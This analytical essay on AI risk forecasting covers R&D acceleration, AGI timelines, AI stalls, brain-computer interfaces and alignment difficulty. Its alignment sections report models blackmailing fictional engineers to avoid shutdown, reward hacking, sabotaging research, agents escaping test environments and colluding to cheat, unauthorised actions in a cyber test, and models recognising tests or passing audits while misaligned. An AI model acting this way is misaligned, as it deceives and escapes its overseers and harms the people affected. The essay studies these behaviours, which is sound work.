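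The difference matters for a stall because a speed-up due mainly to AI labour could largely survive a chip shortage, while one due to growing computing power would fade. Outsiders can't yet tell which is the main cause. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

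Google DeepMind has given two rather different accounts of how much AI contributes to its research. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development. It said that AI was automating some of the work but that humans remained involved. On 29 November the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities. According to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026), this meant AI systems helping scientists to design, train and debug their successors. Such help could be important but not speed up the whole process much if people or chips still limit the pace. The two statements also had different purposes, since a safety report is meant to show that risks are under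 control and an interview is a chance to impress.

### When forecasters expect powerful AI

Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive already include a judgement about stalls, because someone who thinks a long stall is likely will expect powerful AI later. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes the LEAP panel's eighth survey, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026 and included a question about AGI. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group whose members wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, published much shorter timelines in November. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecasts two milestones, assuming that nobody deliberately and substantially slows development. Alexander's forecasts likewise assume no international pause.

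| Forecaster | What has to exist | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts | AI on the market that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost of human labour | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median year 2050 |
| LEAP superforecasters | The same | 80% before 2100; if it happens, median year 2047 |
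| Alexander | AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs | 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034, 75% by 2045 |
| AI Futures Project | "Superhuman AI Researcher": a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI | Likely in 2027 |
| AI Futures Project | "Top-Expert-Dominating AI": better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

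LEAP's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts give an 80% chance. Under that assumption, they see a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying by 80% gives overall chances of roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. The question also required most of the panel to agree that AGI exists, which could delay the date a little.

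Different definitions don't explain the gap between the panel's forecasts and the AI Futures Project's. The project gives at least a 35% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The panel gives AGI only about a 20% chance by 2039, even though LEAP's definition is easier to meet in most respects. A company might keep such a system to itself for a year or two, and it might be expensive at first, but neither would account for a difference of decades.

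The experts answered before METR's report on Anthropic, and they may be too cautious, as forecasters have been about AI in the past. In the same survey, they predicted that by the end of 2026 AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed, METR had already measured Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

The AI Futures Project's estimate has little resilience, though. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a figure they later revised to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had hardly changed. In November they concluded that AI's effect on research was five months ahead of the scenario. They relied mainly on METR's report, from which they calculated that AI was speeding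 up progress by a factor of 1.7. Even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

When something that unlikely seems to happen, either the model or the measurement is wrong. The group looked mainly for faults in the model. But the bottom of METR's range, a total speed-up of 1.3 times, would have been much less unlikely under the model, and Tadepalli's correction would also reduce AI's contribution. Several simple extrapolations in the November update give dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, but they rely on much of the same evidence from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

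### Prevented or only delayed

How much a stall lowers p(doom) depends on the forecast's horizon. Suppose all the danger comes from the arrival of powerful AI, which carries a 10% risk of catastrophe. The LEAP experts' dates for AGI give a 40% chance of arrival by 2050 and 80% by 2100, so the risk of catastrophe is 4% by 2050 and 8% by 2100. An eleven-year stall, nearly twice as long as either historical winter, would cut the chance of arrival by 2050 to what it had been for 2039, about 20%. That would halve the risk by 2050 to 2%, but the risk by 2100 would fall only to about 7.4%, and the risk with no time limit wouldn't fall at all.

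Alexander said the same of a deliberate pause, remarking that "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". A stall prevents a catastrophe only if it lasts indefinitely or if people use the time to make powerful AI less dangerous. Even a temporary stall would give people alive today more years before they face the danger, a benefit that an estimate without a time horizon leaves out. A stall also brings other dangers. Alexander guesses that over thirty years without powerful AI, humanity would have a 5% chance of destroying itself with biological weapons, 5% with nuclear weapons and 5% through social decline.

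LEAP's ninth survey asked how the speed of progress up to 2030 would affect the risk of an AI-caused global catastrophe. In the slow scenario AI is only a capable assistant to human workers by 2030. In the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. Forecasting Research Institute reports these expert medians:

| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
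|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The experts' median estimate for 2100 is five times as high with rapid progress as with slow progress. Even this effect is smaller than the one in the invented scenario table, where certainty of a stall cut the risk from 15.5% to 1%. The slow scenario describes only the next few years, and progress could speed up again afterwards.

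The experts also seem to expect slow progress to do more than delay the risk. Their estimate reaches 1% by 2030 if progress is rapid and by 2050 if it is slow, a gap of 20 years. It reaches 2% in about 2035 if progress is rapid, on a straight line between their figures, and in 2100 if it is slow, a gap of 65 years. A fixed delay would make the two gaps equal. Panelists' written explanations suggest that the difference is partly because fast progress leaves governments and society less time to adapt. The experts may also take slow progress until 2030 as a sign that AI will advance more slowly, or be less powerful, for the rest of the century.

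If AI progress is rapid, the median expert puts the risk of a global catastrophe from any cause by 2100 at 15% and attributes about two-thirds of that risk to AI. If progress is slow, AI's share is roughly 30%, which together with the 2% risk from AI implies a total of about 7%. Slow progress would therefore cut the risk from AI by four-fifths but the total by only about half, because other catastrophes would remain possible.

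The kind of stall also affects what happens when it ends. During a winter, funding for safety research would probably disappear along with other AI funding, while computers kept getting cheaper for other reasons. Developers could then restart with far more computing power and advance quickly. A hardware plateau seems safer in this respect, because there would be no stock of unused chips, and safety researchers would still have jobs and current models to study.

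A stall caused by the limits of current methods could end the most suddenly. If language models stopped improving in 2028 and someone found a better method in 2035, that person could use data centres already built for language models, and might not need many of them. By one rough estimate, a human brain performs 3 × 10²³ operations over a lifetime, about a three-thousandth of what it took to train GPT-6 Astra. But the success of language models is the main reason to expect powerful AI soon. If they stopped improving before reaching it, a better method might take decades to find, and researchers would have had that time to prepare.

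### Signs of a stall

The strongest sign of an AI winter would be customers across the industry cutting their spending. Trouble at one company is weaker evidence. In early December 2026, Radar Digital reported that OpenAI's revenue was stagnating and that the company was forecast to burn $45 billion in cash. That should raise the probability of a crash somewhat, but OpenAI's customers may have moved to competitors.

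Slower deliveries of chips and memory would be good evidence of a hardware plateau but weak evidence that AI progress will stall. A better test is whether capabilities keep improving at the old rate after training runs stop growing. If they still did two years later, forecasters could largely disregard hardware limits. If improvement slowed, Alexander's worry that algorithms depend on compute more than he expected would look right.

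If current methods were reaching a limit, larger efforts would bring smaller improvements. There is one ambiguous hint of this already. METR estimates that the ability of OpenAI's models to predict text has improved four to ten times faster since the start of 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025, but the models' measured capabilities haven't accelerated to match. Researchers don't agree on why. Capabilities are still rising, and Kaplan's comparison of the Sonnet models illustrates that either measure can improve faster than the other.

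Evidence that AI is speeding up research at several companies would make a stall seem less likely, especially if evaluators could publish their findings. If 2028 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, and nobody has deliberately slowed AI development, the extrapolations behind the AI Futures Project's forecast will have failed, and forecasters should give more weight to a long stall.

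## If people are enhanced first: brain-computer interfaces and related routes

People could use a long stall to prepare for powerful AI, for example by improving human minds. Yudkowsky's Manifold market gave 3% to an option that included this and required a worldwide agreement to hold AI back. Several technologists hope brain-computer interfaces could help even without such an agreement. These devices turn recorded brain activity into commands for a computer, and some also stimulate the brain to send information back.

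### The argument and its versions

Advocates argue that brain-computer interfaces would lower the risk of catastrophe by making people think faster or better, so that they could supervise AI or keep pace with it. They differ mainly about what the enhanced people would do.

Elon Musk founded Neuralink, the best-known brain-computer interface company, in 2016. According to Tim Urban in Next Big Idea Club's *Elon Musk Wants Us All To Be Cyborgs*, Musk sees a high-bandwidth connection to AI as the way to reduce existential risk. In *The Merge*, a 2017 blog post, Sam Altman called a merger of humans and machines "probably our best-case scenario". He feared a conflict between two species that both wanted to be dominant, and a merger would leave only one species. He used the term broadly, and counted becoming close friends with a chatbot as a form of merger.

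Trent McConaghy, in *Artificial Superintelligence and Brain-Computer Interfaces*, wants humans to become superintelligent too. Tom Burns, in *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety*, more modestly proposes using interfaces within about five years to help people oversee AI in real time and intervene faster.

Burns's version requires the least from the technology, because a supervisor who notices a dangerous action slightly sooner might be able to stop it even if the AI is far more intelligent. McConaghy's requires abilities that no human has ever had. Altman's depends on the AI's goals, because merging a person with an AI that has different goals would not remove the conflict between them.

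Investors have put $252 million into Merge Labs, which Altman co-founded. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) describes an expectation in Silicon Valley that people will be willing, "and perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. In *Investing in Merge Labs* (2026), OpenAI says that interfaces will give people a more natural way to interact with AI. That could make the interfaces a good product without making people any safer.

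### What implants could do in 2026

Few people have implants, but the number is growing quickly. Xing, Zhang and Tu (2026), in *Clinical safety assessment of implanted brain-computer interfaces*, cite one review of 67 participants in long-term trials between 1998 and 2023, and a broader one of 214 patients. By mid-November 2026, about 120 people in China alone had carried an implant for more than a month, according to 科技区角's *中国脑机接口植入患者人数已达120人* (2026). Neuralink had 21 participants in January 2026 and more than 30 by late November.

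China approved an implant for sale in March 2026, apparently the first country to do so. It drives an air-powered glove that helps people with spinal cord injuries to grasp things, and doctors have written 12 commercial prescriptions for it. Neuralink's device is still experimental. *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* (Silverman, 2026) reports that the company has American approval for its first pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Neuralink hasn't announced how many people will take part or when the trial will end.

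The best evidence of everyday use comes from a man paralysed by amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which had also made his speech very hard to understand. *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) followed him for nearly two years. He used his implant at home for more than 3,800 hours, produced almost two million words with it and kept a full-time job. When he repeated sentences from a screen, the system got more than 99% of the words right at about 31 words a minute. When he mouthed them silently, he reached about 50 words a minute with 96.5% accuracy. In conversation, which was harder, only 53% of his sentences came out entirely correct without editing.

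Two earlier speech implants, reviewed in *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces*, were faster but made many more errors. Another paralysed man typed by attempting finger movements, and with practice his speed rose from 30–40 characters a minute to 110, according to *Learning-related population dynamics in right and left dorsal premotor cortex*. For comparison, the table includes healthy people's speeds from *Toward the Clinical Translation of Implantable Brain–Computer Interfaces for Motor Impairment*.

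| Method | Words per minute | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Typing by attempted finger movements | About 22 (110 characters) | Not compared here |
| Healthy person typing on a phone | 36 | Not compared here |
| Speech implant in daily home use | 56 | 92% of sentences at least mostly correct |
| Earlier speech implant, large vocabulary | 62 | 76% of words correct |
| Earlier speech implant with a talking avatar | 78 | 75% of words correct |
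| Healthy person in conversation | 160 | Not compared here |

The speech implants are faster than typing on a phone, but so is dictation for a healthy person. The implants read signals from the part of the brain that controls the mouth and throat, and they decode attempts to speak rather than finished thoughts, so their speed depends on how fast the user can attempt to speak.

The man with ALS has 256 electrodes in his brain. Surgeons have tried surface arrays with 1,024 channels, but only briefly, during operations. A human brain has roughly 86 billion neurons, so even a thousand channels record only a tiny part of its activity.

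None of these studies shows anyone exceeding normal human ability. They were designed to restore communication or movement. *Superintelligence Superintimate* (2026), which is about medical implants that use AI, explicitly excludes "speculative enhancement". Noland Arbaugh, Neuralink's first patient, can play chess by thinking about where the cursor should go (Vance, *The Merge*), but he still has to choose the moves himself.

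Testing implants in healthy people would be hard to justify at present. In BrainGate, a long-running American trial, 14 participants had 68 device-related adverse events over a combined 33 years of use. Most were minor, but six were serious, or about one every five and a half years. Someone who can't speak or move may reasonably accept that risk. A healthy person would want a large benefit, and nobody has demonstrated one. In 2017 MIT Technology Review's *With Neuralink, Elon Musk promises human-to-human telepathy. Don’t believe it* identified only one healthy person with a brain implant, a scientist who had experimented on himself and suffered life-threatening complications.

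### Could enhanced people keep up with AI?

Timing is the most obvious problem. NeuroPace, which makes an implant that detects and stops epileptic seizures, took 16 years to get from its founding to approval. Neuralink has taken ten years to reach its first pivotal trial, which concerns paralysis. Interfaces will come far too late if the AI Futures Project is right that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. But developers have three decades if AGI is about as likely to arrive after the late 2050s as before, as the LEAP experts forecast.

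Supporters can reply that AI will speed up interface research too. OpenAI's collaboration with Merge Labs includes scientific models and tools for this purpose, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI invests in Merge Labs*. AI could well improve decoders and electrode designs quickly, but doctors still have to watch patients for years to find out whether an implant remains safe. An AI system able to make most of that monitoring unnecessary might be powerful enough to cause the catastrophe, in which case enhancement would arrive after the danger had begun.

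It is also doubtful whether communication speed is what limits human supervisors. niplav, in *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, a blogger's collection of arguments on both sides, points out that someone at a keyboard can probably do everything that someone with an interface can do, just more slowly. Suppose communication takes up a fraction f of a supervisor's time and an interface makes it s times as fast. The supervisor's overall speed then rises by a factor of

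1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If communication takes a fifth of a supervisor's time, tripling its speed makes the supervisor only 15% faster. Even instantaneous communication would make the supervisor only 25% faster, because they spend the other four-fifths of their time understanding the problem and deciding what to do.

Interfaces might help with thinking itself. niplav's list of possibilities includes better long-term memory, holding about eleven items in mind instead of seven, and sending another person a complicated mental model without explaining it. These would address the real bottleneck, but they require much more than decoding attempted speech.

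A larger improvement could still be temporary. If an interface makes people k times as effective and AI's abilities double every T years, AI cancels the gain after

T × log₂ k

years. With AI doubling every year, a twofold improvement buys one year and a tenfold improvement about 3.3 years. Human abilities would have to keep improving at a similar rate to stay level. This calculation is unfair to the more modest proposals, though, because a supervisor doesn't need to match an AI system in order to stop it. Checking a plan is often easier than making one, and even a year could be valuable if it came just before developers deployed a dangerous system.

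A direct connection might also make people easier to manipulate. niplav worries that an unaligned AI with write access to the nervous system could take control of the user, since human brains have had no chance to evolve defences against attacks on neurons. Present speech implants only read from the brain. Other experimental implants already send signals into it, but far too crudely to control anyone. Xing and colleagues describe a study in which five people received more than 170 million electrical pulses over up to ten years, mainly to produce sensations of touch. Some sensations outlasted the stimulation, usually for less than ten seconds, and none needed treatment.

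Read-only interfaces would avoid most of this danger. Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* quotes Neuralink's DJ Seo describing something close to one, in which people would address an AI model faster than they can speak and hear its answers through earphones. But they could take in those answers only as fast as they can listen, so the safer design gives up part of the benefit, and it wouldn't make the AI's answers honest.

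Merging has a more basic problem. An AI whose goals conflict with the human's has a reason to remove the human's ability to interfere, and if the AI shares the human's goals, somebody has already solved alignment and the merger isn't needed for safety. The best reply is that interfaces could help with alignment before any merger, by giving researchers better information about what people value or helping them follow an AI system's reasoning in real time. Nobody has shown that brain recordings would tell researchers more about people's values than asking them does.

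Finally, enhancement would speed up AI developers as well as safety researchers. niplav suggests that an interface company could offer its technology only to people working on alignment, but its owners would have to want that. OpenAI has invested in Merge Labs, and Musk, who controls Neuralink, also develops the Grok chatbot, so both have reason to enhance the people building their AI systems. niplav thinks the benefits and harms of enhancing intelligence without wisdom would probably cancel out. After collecting the arguments, niplav rated interfaces about 1.5 times more valuable for alignment than before, but still preferred other safety research.

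### Brain emulation and genetic enhancement

Brain emulation would reproduce a particular person's brain in software. The emulated person might keep human values and could run faster than a biological brain, or as many copies, so emulating safety researchers would give them much more working time. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published a wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly 600,000 times as many. Besides the wiring, an emulation has to reproduce how the neurons behave and how their connections change.

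In *If your AGI x-risk estimates are low*, Colbourn (2023) asked people with low estimates which scenarios they were counting on for a good outcome. They mentioned regulation, easier alignment, gradual progress and the difficulty of conquering humanity, but nobody gave human enhancement as a reason. It came up only when Andy McKenzie asked Matthew Barnett, who had described a future in which AI does nearly every job, whether emulated humans with cognitive upgrades could compete with software AI.

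Barnett expected AI to be better than humans at almost every cognitive task by the time anyone could emulate a human brain, and he thought software would be easier to improve than emulations. He thought merging with AI might help people keep up with the world in general, but he didn't expect it to let them overtake ordinary software. McKenzie agreed that AGI would very likely come before emulation. But he expected people to become afraid of a takeover around the time they were retiring from all jobs, and to put great effort into making emulations competitive in important areas such as judgment, perhaps with the help of regulation.

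McKenzie's scenario assumes that people still control enough money and political power to do this after AGI arrives, so it offers no protection against an early takeover. It could help against slower disempowerment, which Barnett described elsewhere as a future in which people hand over power to nearly aligned AI systems whose values drift over years or decades. Emulated humans in important positions might slow that drift, provided that they remained recognisably human. McKenzie admitted that his idea might stretch the definition.

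Genetic enhancement is closer to practical use, but its effects take a generation. By 2025 American companies were selling embryo tests that predict intelligence. Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. Better predictors could increase the gain, but a child conceived in 2026 would be only 23 or 24 in 2050. Drugs or gene therapies for adults would avoid the wait, if anyone found one with a large effect on intelligence.

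### How much it should lower an estimate

Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of catastrophe at 10% and thinks that effective enhancement would halve it. If enhancement has a 1% chance of arriving in time within the next ten years, the estimate falls to 9.95%. With a 20% chance by 2100, it falls to 9%. Enhancement should therefore have almost no effect on a forecast for the next decade and a small effect on one for the century. This fits the invented scenario table, where doubling the share of futures with enhancement hardly changed the total.

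Even the century figure may overstate the benefit of enhancement. Enhancement is most likely to arrive in time if AI stalls or governments hold it back. A forecaster who has already lowered the estimate because people would use a delay well shouldn't subtract the same benefit again. The LEAP experts' long timelines leave the most room for enhancement, but they put the risk at only 5% by 2100. If enhancement halved that risk in a fifth of futures, the overall estimate would fall by half a percentage point.

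In a convincing experiment, people would try to catch errors and hidden sabotage in the work of an AI system more capable than they are. Some would use a brain-computer interface and others a keyboard and microphone, and both groups would have the same AI assistants. If the interface group caught many more problems, and kept that advantage when the researchers switched to a more capable AI system, enhancement would deserve far more weight in forecasts. Volunteers who already have implants could take part in a first version, so no healthy person would need surgery.

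## If alignment turns out easier, or harder, than expected

The difficulty of alignment mattered far more than enhancement in the invented scenario table. But the table had only two levels of difficulty, and people who call alignment "hard" can mean very different things.

### What "easy" could mean

*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (Evan Hubinger, writing as evhub, 2025) uses a graph by Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah that spreads probability over levels of alignment difficulty. The levels mean roughly the following:

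| Level | What alignment would take |
|---|---|
| Trivial | Ordinary training is enough |
| Steam engine | Developers fix failures as they appear, without much theory, as engineers did with exploding boilers |
| Apollo programme | A huge, well-organised research effort |
| P versus NP (a famous open problem in computer science) | A theoretical breakthrough that nobody knows how to reach |
| Impossible | No method works, so the only safe choice is not to build such systems |

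These difficulty levels are not probabilities of catastrophe. People could learn from each boiler explosion and build better boilers, but a steam-engine problem could still be fatal if nobody survived the first serious failure of a very capable AI system. And people could survive an Apollo-sized problem if they put in a comparable effort. Opinions of AI companies also depend on how hard alignment is. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, writes that Anthropic's goal seems achievable if safety mainly requires care and excellent operations, but that things look grim for everyone if the problems go well beyond that.

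The difficulty of alignment also depends on its aim. An AI system that shares all human values is much harder to build than one that just has no goal of taking over. Someone who thinks the first kind can't be built could still think a takeover unlikely.

Scott Alexander, writing on Astral Codex Ten, thinks the risk depends substantially on how much effort goes into safety. He defines a point of no return, after which humans would have no plausible chance of stopping an AI that wanted to eliminate them. He estimates a 50% chance that the first AIs past that point would want to eliminate humanity if companies pursued safety only as far as normal commercial incentives encourage, and a 20% chance with companies' current efforts. He also thinks a very good alignment team with plenty of computing power and time would lower p(doom) by 20 percentage points compared with a mediocre, rushed one.

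Alexander calls himself more optimistic about alignment than most people who think about AI safety, while Hubinger calls the problem hard. Alexander's 20% is still higher than Hubinger's "over 10%" because it has no deadline and assumes that AI passes the point of no return. Alexander gives a 25% chance that this happens within three years of AGI and a 50% chance within ten. If that delay is independent of when AGI arrives, these figures and his dates for AGI imply a roughly 20% chance of passing the point of no return by 2036. His chance of an AI that wants to eliminate humanity and can no longer be stopped by 2036 is then about 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, less than half of Hubinger's figure for the same period.

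Easy alignment wouldn't remove all the danger. If the first AIs past the point of no return don't eliminate humanity, Alexander gives a 30% chance that human potential is permanently damaged in some other way, for example because AI is only partly aligned or faithfully serves an abhorrent regime. Combined with his 20% chance that those first AIs do eliminate humanity, the total risk is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 44%, again assuming AI reaches that point.

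### The case for easy

Before language models, many people worried that nobody could write down everything humans care about, so an AI system would pursue some incomplete version of it. Language models have learned a great deal about human values from human writing. Developers can have a model judge answers against written principles and then train a model on those judgements, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. A model can learn what people value without adopting those values as its goals, but developers can use what it has learned to train it.

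A second reason for optimism comes from experiments in which researchers trained models on one narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, and the models began to behave badly in unrelated situations as well. Alexander takes this "emergent misalignment" as a sign that models represent "good" and "evil", by human standards, as fairly unified concepts. If so, training a model to behave well in some situations might make it behave well in others too.

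Supporters of the easy view also rely on developers' ability to test their systems and discard the bad ones. If systems improve gradually, most failures will appear while the systems can still do little harm. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened and insulted users. Anyone who took that as evidence that alignment is hard should count the rarity of such behaviour in later chatbots as evidence that it is easy.

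Alexander's 20% rests mainly on the hope that AI will do the alignment research. An AI might not need to be smarter than the best human researchers to solve alignment, because developers could run millions of copies of it and get the equivalent of centuries of work. If such an AI arrives before one that could take over, people may get a solution in time.

He is not sure it will arrive first. Companies train AI mostly on tasks with clear right answers, and alignment is partly a philosophical problem. A misaligned system might also do poor safety research on purpose. But Alexander points out that it would want its successor to share its goals, so it would need to do good alignment research for itself while giving people a fake version. That is harder than just doing bad work, and people would be more likely to catch it.

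### The case for hard

Training rewards whatever the grader accepts. Suppose honest work on a difficult task succeeds 30% of the time, and graders accept half of convincing fakes. Faking then earns more reward than honest work, so training strengthens it. If graders accept only 10% of fakes, honest work earns more. As tasks get harder, honest work succeeds less often and fakes become harder to spot, so faking could begin to earn more reward just when AI systems start doing work that people can't check. Many current models already cheat on tasks to get a higher score, which is called reward hacking.

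Good behaviour may also fail to carry over to new situations. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares this to training a network to recognise forks by showing it ordinary metal ones from several angles. Most safety tests are like showing it another metal fork of a similar design. Going from chatbot to "running the world" is more like showing it a two-pronged wooden fork from below, through a glass table, against the light.

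People who expect alignment to be easy can reply that capabilities have carried over to new situations surprisingly well. But there is reason to expect alignment to carry over less well. An AI system with a false belief will often fail at something, notice, and correct the belief, whereas a system with the wrong goal can succeed at everything it tries and get no evidence from the world that the goal is wrong.

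These arguments allow for current models behaving well. evhub considers most current language models "pretty well aligned" and says he would probably choose Claude 3 Opus's values over a typical human's, but he remains very worried about later systems. If current models behave well because people can still check most of what they do, their behaviour is weak evidence about systems whose work people can't follow.

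Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are further towards the hard end. Soares put the chance of ruin above 90% in 2022, and nothing since has reassured either of them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes a year in which AI agents broke out of their test environments and coordinated to cheat on tasks. An optimist can reply that these agents were caught, and that a gradual process should produce clumsy failures. Still, the incidents make it hard to believe that alignment is at the trivial level on Olah's scale, because ordinary training evidently wasn't enough to prevent them. They are much weaker evidence on whether alignment is as hard as building the steam engine or as hard as the Apollo program.

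### An experiment in teaching reasons

The best experimental evidence in 2026 that alignment may be easier than expected came from Anthropic. In earlier tests, models from several companies had sometimes blackmailed fictional engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause and tried to fix it. They concluded that Claude 4's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so a model acting on its own fell back on what it had learned from its original training text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

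The team then gave different kinds of extra training to Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved in three fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The amounts are in tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

| Extra training | Amount | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
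| Similar dilemmas, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | About 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | About 1% |

Training on the advice worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test, even though the model in the advice examples was only talking to a user and had no chance to misbehave. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each piece to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. When the team skipped that step, the rate was 19%.

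In separate audits of a wider range of behaviour, training on dilemmas like those in the test did not reduce misbehaviour. A developer could therefore have achieved an excellent test score without fixing the wider problem. The model trained on advice did best on an older version of these audits. In other experiments, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Similar gains survived a later round of reinforcement learning, which is encouraging because later training could easily have undone them.

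Progress on a steam-engine problem would look like this. Researchers found a failure, identified a likely cause, and fixed it in a way that also helped elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues caution that they worked mostly with small and medium-sized models, and they don't believe their methods would stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encouraged that. Anthropic designed the training and ran the audits itself, so a replication at another company would strengthen the evidence a lot.

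A measured rate near zero also provides only limited reassurance. If a model misbehaves in none of 1,000 independent runs, its true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. A million similar situations in real use might then produce up to 3,000 cases.

Seven months later, another Anthropic team was more pessimistic. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues had also found that the obvious training generalised badly, and even their better methods left a gap between what a model said Claude believes and what it said it believes itself. Lindsey's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, sees many failures because other teams ask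 it to explain them. Still, if teaching reasons had largely solved the problem in May, we would not expect Lindsey to write in December that training "often generalizes poorly". Together, the two results make it less likely that alignment is trivial, but they don't settle how hard it is.

### Low risk for which reason?

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, hidden misalignment across most situations. The company based this on its experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately harmful training, a review of how it had trained the current models, and an alignment audit. It judged that each made such misalignment "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support "very unlikely" only if they are at least partly independent. If models can recognise tests, that would weaken both the audit and the evidence from earlier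 models, which rests partly on earlier audits. Anthropic acknowledged this limitation, writing that such awareness "may be more prevalent than we believe".

The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that the company's overall rating for the risk from misalignment had risen from "very low" to "low" since its previous report. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, in which Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed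 it but removed nothing.

METR agrees that the risk is low, but that conclusion would mislead anyone forecasting the next decade. If a model has a 20% chance of being badly misaligned, and a misaligned model has a 1% chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, the risk is 0.2%. If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned, but the second probability rises to 50%, the risk is 10%. When the risk is low because models have weak capabilities, alignment could still be easy or hard, so the low risk should hardly lower an estimate for 2050.

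### When a model recognises a test

A safety test is most informative when the model behaves as it would in real use. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its main disagreement was that the alignment assessment might be weaker because the model recognized tests. The problem has since grown. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, found that an early version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

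The 96% doesn't mean that the model was sure it was being tested, or that its suspicion made it behave better. A perfectly aligned model would also notice that a scenario looks artificial, and a more intelligent one would notice more often. We also need to know how often the model suspects a test during ordinary work. If it does so in 90% of real tasks, its suspicion is only weak evidence of a test (a likelihood ratio of 96/90, or about 1.07). If the rate is only 5%, the ratio is about 19, and a model that wanted to behave differently under observation would have good evidence to act on.

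Models may also recognise tests without writing that they have. Lindsey reports that Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Counting how often models write that they suspect a test will therefore become less reliable, and his team now looks for signs of misalignment in a model's internal activity instead.

Anthropic and AISI have already disagreed about whether better behaviour shows better alignment. In an AISI cybersecurity test, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). When the two organisations investigated, newer models behaved better. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that they disagree about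 whether to credit improved training or the models' awareness of being evaluated, even though both had access to far more evidence than most forecasters have.

### How one result can support both sides

A worked example shows why. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is misaligned, which is odds of 1:4. An aligned model would pass a certain audit 95% of the time, and a misaligned one 20% of the time. The model passes. The likelihood ratio is 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21, so the new odds are

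0.25 × 0.21 ≈ 0.053,

which is a probability of 5%.

Another forecaster also starts at 20% but expects a misaligned model to recognise the audit and pass it 80% of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 0.80/0.95, or about 0.84, and the odds fall only to 0.21, a probability of about 17%. The two forecasters saw the same result and differ only in how they expect a misaligned model to behave in an audit, but the second forecaster's estimate is now more than three times the first's.

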